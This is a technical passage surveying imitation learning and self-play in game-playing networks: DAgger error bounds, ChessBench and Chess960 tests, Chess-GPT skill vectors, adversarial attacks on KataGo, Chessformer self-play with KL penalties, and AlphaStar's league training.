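If a network plays T moves, each costing between 0 and 1, and has an error rate of ε in the teacher's positions, its expected total cost J(π) exceeds the teacher's, J(π*), by at most T²ε. This is because the network makes a first error with a probability of at most Tε, and that error can spoil up to T moves. For 40 moves and an error rate of 0.01, the extra cost is at most 40² × 0.01 = 16.

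The limit of 16 is higher than 7.2 because it is calculated as if every first error came at the start of the game. But the worst case does grow almost quadratically with the length of the game. Doubling the game to 80 moves raises the worst-case number of errors from 7.2 to 25.3, while the number without compounding only doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Labelling the learner's own positions

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher plays first, and the network learns to predict its moves. Then the network plays, and the teacher labels each position that comes up with the move it would have chosen. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new network on all of them, and repeats. After enough rounds, at least one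 of the networks satisfies:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate any one policy could achieve over all the positions collected, and u is the most that a single wrong move can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Leaving out the constant, an error rate of 1 percent over 40 moves gives an extra cost of 0.4 if u is 1, and 2 if u is 5. If one wrong move can ruin the whole game, u is 40 and the extra cost is 16 again. A chess player can often recover from a slightly inaccurate move, but seldom from losing the queen. DAgger teaches a network to play on after its mistakes, but good play afterwards can't always repair them.

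The method also needs a teacher that can label any position on request, so it works with an engine but not with a database of human games. ChessBench provides part of the benefit without the repeated rounds, because Stockfish labelled positions from human games, including many reached through mistakes Stockfish would not have made.

### When the quadratic cost disappears

According to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ordinary behavioural cloning often avoids the quadratic cost. They studied the usual training loss, −log p(a|s), and proved that with probability at least 1 − δ:

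J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is a reward, so higher is better. R is the range of possible total rewards, n is the number of games the teacher played, and |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent. The length of the game, T, does not appear. If only the result counts, scored from 0 to 1, R is 1 and longer games do not increase the lost reward. If every move earns a separate reward of up to 1, R equals T and the lost reward grows linearly with the length of the game.

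This is consistent with the earlier bound because Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per move fixed, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of training games fixed, and longer games contain more moves to learn from. Summed over a game, the loss is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the teacher's whole sequence of moves, so training reduces the chance that the network departs from the teacher anywhere in the game. Until it departs, it meets only positions the teacher would also have reached. If the chance of departing is 33 percent and only the result counts, the network's expected score is at most 33 percentage points below the teacher's, however badly it plays afterwards. Keeping that chance at 33 percent over 80 moves requires an error rate of about 0.5 percent per move.

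Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. The gap between the imitator and its teacher did not grow as the task got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

The proof has three conditions that matter for chess:

- The network must use the same weights for every move, which chess networks do. With separate weights for each move number, the quadratic cost returns when every move earns a reward.
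- The teacher must always choose the same move in the same position. People don't, and with a teacher who varies, the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. Halving it then takes four times as many games instead of twice as many. If every move also earns a reward, the number of games needed can again grow quadratically with length, even when the learner can query the teacher.
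- The network must be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly. This is doubtful when the teacher searches and the network does not. If some errors remain however many games the network sees, the fixed error rate in Ross and Bagnell's bound may describe it better.

Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method of querying the teacher can improve on cloning for every possible set of policies. They caution that querying may still help in practice, for example when the network cannot represent the teacher.

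### Indecision in won positions

Some failures during a game have causes other than distribution shift. Ruoss and colleagues found that their networks sometimes failed to finish games they were winning easily. This happened because ChessBench labels every forced checkmate as a 100 percent chance of winning, which discards Stockfish's count of the moves to mate.

In one game against a person rated 2145, the 9M transformer could force mate in three moves with one knight check or in five with another. Both checks had the same label, and the network chose the slower one. That would have been harmless if it had then carried out the mate in five. But it has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may switch to a different winning line on each turn, making moves that are correct according to the labels but bring checkmate no closer.

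The same thing can happen without a forced mate. The network's top bin covers winning chances above about 99.2 percent, or advantages of more than about 13 pawns by the conversion formula. A player with several extra pieces may have many moves in that bin. Delay is dangerous because each extra move is another chance to blunder. At a blunder rate of 0.5 percent per move, 60 unnecessary moves would give a 26 percent chance of at least one blunder.

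This is why Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated each of its top five moves above 99 percent. In these positions, the player relied on Stockfish's search to finish the game, although it was described as playing without search.

A network that reproduced every ChessBench label would still be indecisive when it is winning, and DAgger would only add more positions labelled 100 percent. Labelling a mate in three slightly higher than a mate in five would fix this directly. Training on game results has the same flaw, since AlphaGo Zero's target for a win is 1 however long the win takes.

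### Unusual positions and chess variants

To test distribution shift directly, Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270M-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move in ChessBench positions. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those where White has three queens or one side has two bishops on the same color of square. They then tested the network on the kinds of positions they had removed and on stranger ones. Nothing in the program prevented it from choosing an illegal move.

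| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-color bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
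| Up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network's knowledge of how the pieces move clearly carried over to boards it had never seen. In the unusual puzzles, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king. The quality of its moves is harder to judge. It did almost as well on the unusual puzzles as on ordinary ones, but a puzzle has only one good move. In game positions with extra pieces, its agreement with Stockfish fell to about half the normal level. Some of that drop may come from ties between moves, since a player with three queens often has many winning moves and which one Stockfish ranks first is partly arbitrary.

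The results for shuffled starting positions also need to be compared with random choice. Mészáros and colleagues note that Stockfish and the network both avoid one-square pawn moves in these positions, which leaves about 12 moves. A random choice among those would match Stockfish's top move about 8 percent of the time, so the network's 22.7 percent shows some skill. The network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves 88.8 percent of the time, but a random choice would do so about 83 percent of the time.

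Full games showed a clearer loss of strength. In standard chess, the network ranked between levels 2 and 3 of a deliberately weakened Stockfish. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, it ranked between levels 0 and 1. But its ratings against people and bots on Lichess were almost the same, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The similar Lichess ratings may therefore mean that the network and its opponents both played worse in Chess960.

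In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network's Horde rating on Lichess was 1178, higher than only 8.4 percent of players. It came last in a tournament against five levels of a Stockfish version built for variants, winning 76 of its 500 games. According to the paper's text, the network won all 76 as Black, but the results table implies 31 wins as White and 45 as Black.

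Even a small rate of illegal moves adds up over a game. The network's moves were legal 99.92 percent of the time in standard chess, 99.36 percent in Chess960 and 95.96 percent in Horde. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 would be about 3 percent in standard chess, 23 percent in Chess960 and 81 percent in Horde.

These experiments start the network in unfamiliar positions and show that its moves get worse there, which is one part of the argument that errors compound. They don't measure how often the network's own errors would lead it into such positions in an ordinary game.

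### Did random openings make the network imitate weak players?

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports a much larger drop in a network trained on human games. Like ChessFormer in the previous section, the network takes only the written moves as input and predicts the next character. It has 50 million weights and was trained on 16 million Lichess games. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated roughly 1300, it won 69.6 percent of games from the normal starting position but only 16.7 percent when each game began with 20 random moves.

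Novelty alone does not explain the low win rate, because in a sample of 100 of the model's ordinary games, every one had left the training data by the tenth turn. Random moves can also give either side a winning position by luck, but that would pull the win rate towards 50 percent, not far below it.

Karvonen proposed that the model was imitating weak players. People who open with random-looking moves are usually weak, so an accurate predictor should predict weak moves to follow. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, he tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations. The probe was trained to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050, and it was right 90.5 percent of the time in normal games. In games with random openings, it classified 99.4 percent of players as weak. This result is only suggestive, because the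 probe, like the model, was trained on normal games and might be unreliable after random openings.

In a second test, Karvonen changed the network's activations directly. He averaged them separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, took the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector", and added it to the activations as the network played. The table also includes a smaller model with 25 million weights.

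| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50M, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50M, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25M, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25M, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector raised the larger model's win rate by 26.5 percentage points after random openings but by only 2.7 points from the normal start, as one would expect if the random moves had made the model imitate weaker players. It recovered 50 percent of the wins lost after random openings for the larger model and 46 percent for the smaller one.

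The other half remains unexplained. The model may really play worse in strange positions, for example because it tracks the pieces less accurately. The skill vector is also a crude tool, since adding too much of it makes the model output random characters. A better intervention might recover more. Karvonen says he can't tell which explanation is right.

This explanation does not apply to the network that Mészáros and colleagues tested. Stockfish had labelled each of the network's training positions with a strong move, whoever was playing, so the labels did not teach it to play badly when the position suggested weak players.

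### Adversaries that beat KataGo

A network trained by self-play learns from positions its own play produces, but its opponent in those games has the same habits and weaknesses. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, uses AlphaZero's approach and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat it. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

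The adversary won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 visits (roughly, simulations) per move, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. The attack works even when KataGo searches 10 million visits per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer.

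KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from such ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these networks and tested two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer trained by self-play.

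| Network attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more such training | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
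| Transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. The network had the necessary information, because its input marks moves that this rule forbids. Both this attack and the separately trained ring attack weakened when KataGo searched more, and the ring attack won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

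The defences worked against attacks the networks had already faced. After nine rounds, the defended network beat all the earlier adversaries, but the separately trained adversary needed less than 5 percent as much computation as the network it attacked. To a human player, the new ring attacks differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to stop. The networks had trained on many ring positions without learning the general danger, so a shortage of examples cannot be the whole problem.

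Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely cause of the weakness, since playing against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, but allow that the weakness might come from deep learning more generally. Testing a strong Go network trained only on human games would help separate these explanations. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether later versions are still vulnerable.

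### Which gaps self-play closes

DAgger's analysis helps explain why a network trained by self-play can learn to recover from its own mistakes but still lose to an adversary. Its guarantee covers the positions that a network reaches in a given environment, which in a two-player game includes the opponent. Self-play can train the network on positions it reaches itself, not just those its teacher reached, and a search can supply better moves in the positions that follow its mistakes. But a new opponent changes which positions come up, so good results against copies of itself guarantee little against an adversary.

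Self-play data can also differ from the conditions in which the network is later used. Miłosz and colleagues point out that Lc0's Chessformer learned from games played with search. Without search, it plays worse moves and reaches different positions. They removed this mismatch by training it on games it played without search. This alone would not protect it from an adversary, because the same network still plays both sides in those games. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, an approach AlphaStar had already used in StarCraft.

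## What does self-play add to a network that already imitates a search?

Lc0's Chessformer learned its moves by imitating a search, but it can also play without one. Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve its searchless play by training it further on games in which neither side searched. After a short run, the share of puzzles it solved rose by about one percentage point, and its rating rose by at most about 17 Elo points. Their control experiments also show that self-play can narrow a policy, and that a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at chess.

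### Two mismatches

As the previous section described, a network playing without search reaches different positions from those it trained on, which is one reason to expect self-play to improve it.

The other reason is that the training targets, the search's visit counts, are only a rough guide to which move gives a player without search the best chance of winning. A search may favor a sacrifice because it has calculated the moves that follow. A network that would miss one of those moves might win more often with a quieter move.

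Self-play without search addresses both problems, since the network learns from positions it reaches itself and from how well its own moves turn out. But because the study changed the positions and the training signal together, we can't tell how much each change mattered. Training a version on positions from its own searchless games, with a search supplying the targets as in DAgger, would have helped separate the two effects.

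### The training step

The program plays 1,024 games in parallel and makes one move in each before every update. The network's value output gives each position an expected score v, the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. If a move a leads from position s to position s′, where the opponent is to move, its advantage is:

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Suppose the player's expected score is 0.55 before a move and the opponent's is 0.38 after it. The player's expected score is then 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so A is 0.62 − 0.55 = +0.07 and the update makes the move more likely. This rule gives each move its own credit, whereas AlphaGo's policy-gradient rule gave all the winner's moves the same credit. If the move ends the game, the actual result replaces the estimate 1 − v(s′). The result affects earlier moves only through the value output, which is trained toward the estimate one move later, or toward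 the result on the last move. TD-Gammon learned its values in much the same way.

The full loss is:

loss = −A log π(a|s) + β KL(π_base, π) + 0.2 × value loss

Here π is the policy being trained, π_base is the original network's fixed policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_base. The best value of β was usually 0.01.

Without a penalty, training tends to concentrate the policy on one move, and moves it no longer tries cannot regain probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself causes this concentration, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over all legal moves, including terrible ones. Miłosz and colleagues instead used the original policy to guide which moves should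 keep some probability.

### Forward and reverse KL

Their penalty is the forward KL, which takes the original policy as its first argument, whereas the reverse KL takes the new policy. Suppose the original policy gives two good moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training gradually shifts probability to the first move.

| New probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
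| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.09 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | Infinite | 0.51 |

The forward KL grows without limit as the second move disappears, because it weights that move by its original probability of 0.4. The reverse KL weights the move by its shrinking new probability, so the penalty never exceeds 0.51, and a large enough reward can outweigh it even when the policy drops the move entirely. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) gives the mnemonic that the forward KL covers the full range of the target distribution, while the reverse KL can restrict it. Neither direction helps the network discover moves that the original policy almost ruled out, because the forward KL gives them little weight and the reverse KL penalizes the new policy for trying them.

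Grill and colleagues derived the policy that each penalty produces once training has fully converged. With the reverse KL, a move's probability is proportional to π_base × exp(value/β). With the forward KL, it is β × π_base / (α − value), where α is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. If the first move's expected score is 0.05 higher and β is 0.01, the second move keeps a probability of 7.1 percent under the forward KL and 0.4 percent under the reverse. The forward KL objective has the same form as the one that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate (Grill and colleagues call this direction "reversed").

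The strength of the penalty matters too. If β falls to 0.001, the second move keeps only 0.8 percent even under the forward KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that both directions of the KL tend to favor concentrated policies when the penalty is weak.

Experiments with language models have given conflicting results about which direction of the KL divergence works better. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the forward KL worked significantly better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning, probably because the forward KL kept the model's choices too varied.

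### Strength and puzzle accuracy

Miłosz and colleagues trained each version for 2,000 updates. They tested two ways of choosing moves during training: one sampled from the policy at a fixed temperature of 1, and the other set the temperature according to the uncertainty in the value output's prediction of the result. In one endgame with a single mating move, the original policy gave that move a probability of 68.7 percent. The value output predicted a win with near certainty, so the temperature fell to 0.008 and the program practically always played the mate. In a balanced opening the temperature was 0.89, which left the policy nearly unchanged.

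The table shows each network's accuracy on 100,000 Lichess puzzles and how far its rating differs from the original network's rating of 2374. In these tests, every network played its most probable move.

| Training | Temperature | Puzzles solved | Elo change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 93.9% | 0 |
| Self-play, no penalty | Fixed | 94.0% | −0.5 |
| Self-play, no penalty | Adaptive | 94.1% | +9.8 |
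| Entropy bonus | Fixed | 94.0% | +6.6 |
| Entropy bonus | Adaptive | 94.9% | −5.8 |
| Reverse KL | Fixed | 94.8% | +9.6 |
| Reverse KL | Adaptive | 94.8% | +16.2 |
| Forward KL | Fixed | 94.7% | +16.6 |
| Forward KL | Adaptive | 94.9% | +11.7 |
| Puzzles only, no self-play | – | 96.8% | −258.0 |

With the forward KL, one version had the best accuracy and another had the best rating. The adaptive version also raised accuracy from 77 to 81 percent on the mate-in-four puzzles from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

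The two KL directions produce equally strong networks. The version that gained 16.6 Elo points scored 52.0 percent in 1,000 games against the original network, close to the 52.4 percent expected from that gain. The best reverse KL version scored 54.5 percent in its own 1,000 games.

Each self-play rating has a margin of error of about 8 points, which covers only luck in the games. Miłosz and colleagues trained each version once, so they don't know how much a second run would differ, and they warn that the top result is partly due to selection. The eight self-play versions gained 8 points on average. If all eight were equally strong, luck in the games would typically give the best one a gain of roughly 14 points. The evidence for some improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for a 17-point gain or for any ranking among the top few versions.

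Puzzle accuracy was a poor guide to playing strength even within this one study. The self-play version with an entropy bonus and adaptive temperature solved the most puzzles but had the lowest rating. With a fixed temperature and a bonus 10,000 times stronger than the best setting, the network still solved 83 percent of a smaller puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original.

The version trained only on puzzle solutions made the largest gain in accuracy and lost 730 of its 1,000 games. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since puzzles differ from the positions that the network reaches in its own games. Every puzzle has something to find, so a network trained only on puzzles may well attempt combinations in positions that call for a quiet move. But this version also learned from labelled solutions and had no self-play, so the comparison doesn't isolate the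 effect of the choice of positions.

### How self-play narrows the policy

Ratings based on the most probable move don't measure the rest of the policy. Miłosz and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that a network would play a puzzle's whole solution if it sampled its moves, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each correct move. They averaged these results with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if a network gives some solutions a probability near zero. For two solutions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the ordinary mean is 0.45 and the geometric mean is 0.03.

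They also counted how many different openings of four half-moves it took to cover 95 percent of a network's play. The self-play versions in this table all used the adaptive temperature, and the penalties and bonus had a weight of 0.01.

| Training | Mate-in-five solutions | Puzzles rated 2400 or more | Opening sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.161 | 0.199 | About 22,000 |
| No penalty | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1 |
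| Entropy bonus | 0.011 | 0.103 | 4,100 |
| Reverse KL | 0.126 | 0.178 | 700 |
| Forward KL | 0.169 | 0.236 | 1,400 |

Without a penalty, the network played a single opening sequence 99.9 percent of the time, and its probability of playing a full mate-in-five solution fell to 0.07 times the original network's. On puzzles rated 2400 or more, however, the ordinary mean of its solution probabilities was 0.60, the highest in the study and double the original network's 0.30. It now gave many solutions a probability near one and others a probability near zero.

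The entropy bonus took probability away from solutions and spread it over poor moves. On mate-in-one puzzles, the network's most probable move was almost always right, but the mean probability of the mating move fell from 0.915 to 0.399.

The two KL penalties differed as the two-move example predicts. The reverse KL left the policy about twice as concentrated in the opening and lowered the probability of the hardest puzzle solutions, while the forward KL slightly raised the probability of those solutions. On easier puzzles the reverse KL did a little better. These differences had no visible effect on searchless strength, but they could matter if training continued or if a tree search used the policy as its prior. A narrow prior is one suspected reason AlphaGo's self-play policy guided its search poorly. Miłosz and colleagues did not test their networks with search.

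### Which mistakes self-play corrected

The adaptive version with the forward KL solved 1,405 puzzles that the original network had failed, and failed 383 that the original had solved. Most of the gains were on puzzles that the original network had narrowly missed. Across the 100,000 puzzles, the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 positions, and self-play corrected 1,595 of them.

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Corrected |
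|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | None |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

The original network had ranked the right move second in 71 percent of the positions it got wrong. Self-play corrected 29 percent of these, 11 percent of those where the right move was third, about 5 percent where it was fourth or fifth, and none where it was sixth or lower.

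Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because self-play can reinforce a move only after the network tries it. Sometimes the value output already contained the necessary information. In one puzzle, it gave a queen sacrifice an expected score of 100 percent and every alternative at most 62 percent, yet the policy ranked the sacrifice third. Self-play would reward such a move the first time the network tried it. Miłosz and colleagues also suspect that training restores some winning moves that the network's earlier layers had found and its last layer overrode.

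Sampling may not be the whole explanation. Any small change to a network will first affect choices that were nearly tied, and in the corrected positions the wrong move had typically led by only 6.5 percentage points. The corrections raised the right move's probability by 36 points on average, which is too much to be random variation. Still, a longer run might also have corrected positions where the right move began further behind. The puzzle-trained version provides a check, because it was given the solutions and didn't have to sample them. If it also failed to learn moves that started below 5 percent, sampling could not be the reason.

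### Was imitating the search nearly enough?

The gain may be small because search imitation had already taught the network almost everything it could use without searching. But the training was also very short, using about two million positions, whereas an earlier Chessformer had roughly 100 billion.

Although the run was short, the policy changed enough to collapse onto one opening, so too little training may not be the only reason strength barely changed. The penalty also limits what more training could achieve, because with β fixed, the policy settles at a compromise between higher expected scores and staying close to the original network. Miłosz and colleagues suggest reducing β as training goes on.

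The original network's value output suggests that its policy still had a good deal to learn. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, the network was 92 points stronger when it compared the values of the positions one move ahead than when it chose moves by its policy. Self-play trains the policy on this kind of one-move comparison, yet the best version gained less than a fifth of that difference. The policy may be unable to close the rest of the gap because it has to choose after a single evaluation. Longer runs, repeated several times and with a weakening penalty, would show whether the gain levels off near 17 points or continues towards 92.

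## What did human replays and league self-play each contribute to AlphaStar?

AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, first learned from human games, which put it in the top 16 percent of players. Self-play then raised it to the top 0.2 percent. By contrast, self-play barely improved the chess network in the previous section, which had already learned from a strong search. Human games also shaped AlphaStar's training during self-play, and without them self-play produced a very weak player.

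### A game too large to search

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. A match is played in real time, lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which chooses at each step what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. This gives about 10²⁶ possible choices per step, compared with about 250 in Go. Players also can't see enemy units unless their own units are nearby, so a tree search would have to estimate the opponent's units and actions.

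AlphaStar uses no tree search in training or in play. It samples its actions from a policy network, and self-play trains that network on game outcomes.

### Learning from replays

Vinyals and colleagues trained one network per race by behavioural cloning on 971,000 replays (recorded games) from players in the top 22 percent. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 replays of wins by much stronger players, which raised the win rate against the game's "elite" built-in bot from 87 to 96 percent in one matchup.

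The network also received a summary of the human player's strategy, called z. The summary lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and the types of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network learned from this how people continue after choosing a particular strategy. The team left z blank in 10 percent of cases so that the network could also play without it.

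### Keeping human strategies in play

Self-play started from these supervised networks. It made an action more likely when the game went better than a value network had estimated. During training, the value network also received information about the opponent that was hidden from the player. Without that information, the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82 to 22 percent.

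A network trained on game results can abandon a good strategy before it has learned to play it. Suppose an army of ground units wins half its games, while air units would win only 20 percent at first but 70 percent after long practice. Early attempts with air units usually lose, which tends to make the network choose them less often, so it never gets the practice. Vinyals and colleagues give a similar example, and they used human data in two ways to prevent this problem.

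The first was a KL penalty whenever the policy's action probabilities moved away from those of the supervised network. The second used z. In some games, the program picked a z from a human replay and gave the network extra reward for following that strategy. The reward depended partly on the edit distance between the network's build order and the replay's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If the z included air units, the network was rewarded for building them even while it was still losing with them. In its games against people, AlphaStar played without a z and chose its own strategy.

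### Why plain self-play can go in circles

Self-play can also go in circles, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a network plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, rock averages 0 against a copy of the network, paper averages 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so training shifts the network towards paper. Once paper is common, scissors scores best, and after that rock does. The network returns to where it started even though each version beats the one before it.

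Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against all past versions equally. If the past versions played rock and paper, paper averages 0.5 against them, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the next version plays paper again. Against rock, paper and paper, scissors and paper both average one third. As versions accumulate, the shares of the three moves approach one third each, and no opponent can beat that mixture on average, though the latest version may still play a single move.

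StarCraft has many such cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million sets of three agents from AlphaStar's training in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70 percent of the time.

### The league

AlphaStar used prioritized fictitious self-play because training equally often against all past versions wastes many games on opponents that the network already beats. If the learning agent beats a past player with probability x, it meets that player with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p favors the hardest opponents more strongly. Struggling agents used x(1 − x), which favors opponents of about their own strength. The table shows how often an agent would meet three past players under each rule.

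| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal weights | (1 − x), p = 1 | (1 − x)², p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

AlphaStar's training used a league of 12 agents, four for each race. Each agent regularly added frozen copies of itself to the league as new opponents, and after 44 days the league had almost 900 players. The agents differed mainly in whom they played:

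- Main agents, one per race, were the ones meant to become strong. They played 35 percent of their games against current main agents and 50 percent against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15 percent were against past players they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- Main exploiters, one per race, played only against main agents, to find their weaknesses. If they won less than 20 percent of the time, they played half their games against earlier versions of the main agents.
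- League exploiters, two per race, played against all past players, to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

An exploiter's strategy, such as a surprise attack, can fail against any prepared opponent and still be useful if it forces the main agent to prepare. After adding a copy of itself to the league, a main exploiter always reset to the supervised network's weights, and a league exploiter did so a quarter of the time. Because that network was trained on human replays, the league's variety came partly from them.

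### Results against people

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service, with delays and action limits that a professional player had approved. Battle.net's ratings work much like Elo, and its European server had about 90,000 ranked players. The supervised networks averaged 3,699 points, above 84 percent of players. The final networks scored 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, above 99.8 percent of players.

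Each final rating comes from only 30 new games, but the improvement of more than 2,000 points for every race is far too large to be luck. The tests are weaker evidence of robustness, because opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and so couldn't study it for weaknesses, as researchers later did with KataGo.

### What each part was worth

To separate the contributions, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments on one map with one race. Each row from the third on adds something to the row above.

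| Training | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| Supervised training only | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the supervised network | 1,020 |
| With the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| With the strategy summary z | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters | 1,824 |

On the same scale, the game's "very easy" bot scored 418 and its elite bot 603. Self-play without human data was therefore weaker than a bot meant for beginners. Self-play that started from the supervised network scored only 84 points higher than supervised training alone. Adding the KL penalty and z raised the score by another 520 points, so most of the gain from self-play depended on keeping human strategies in use.

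The size of z's contribution is less certain, because some of the test opponents were trained to follow chosen values of z, and a network trained with z may have been better prepared for them. The choice of test opponents can't explain why the network without human data did so badly, since it also rated below the simple bots. But the experiment was short, and it doesn't show that self-play from scratch would fail with much more computation or a more informative reward.

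Exploiters added 284 points to the main agents' rating. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, using each league's least exploitable mixture of players. The expected score rose from 6 percent with main agents alone to 35 percent with main exploiters added and 62 percent with both kinds of exploiter. Some of this gain may come from the extra computation used to train the exploiters.

Another experiment, without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives an agent's win rate against the past version of itself that was hardest to beat, averaged over training.

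| Opponents | Test Elo | Win rate against hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced agents nearly as strong by Elo as the mixed method did, but they lost the ability to beat some of their earlier versions. This weakness didn't show in their average strength, just as KataGo's weakness against ring attacks didn't show in its play against ordinary opponents.

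### StarCraft from replays alone

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested how well agents could play after training on about 1.4 million recorded human games, with no self-play. Some agents only imitated human actions, while others also used the recorded wins and losses to improve on the imitated policy. The agents' ratings are not on the same scale as the ones above.

| Agent | Elo |
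|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1380 |
| Cloning, then winning games by top players | 1485 |
| Policy updated from recorded results | 1548 |
| Cloning with a learned model of the game | 1425 |
| The same agent with tree search during play | 1578 |
| AlphaStar's best supervised networks | 1545 |
| AlphaStar Final | 2968 |

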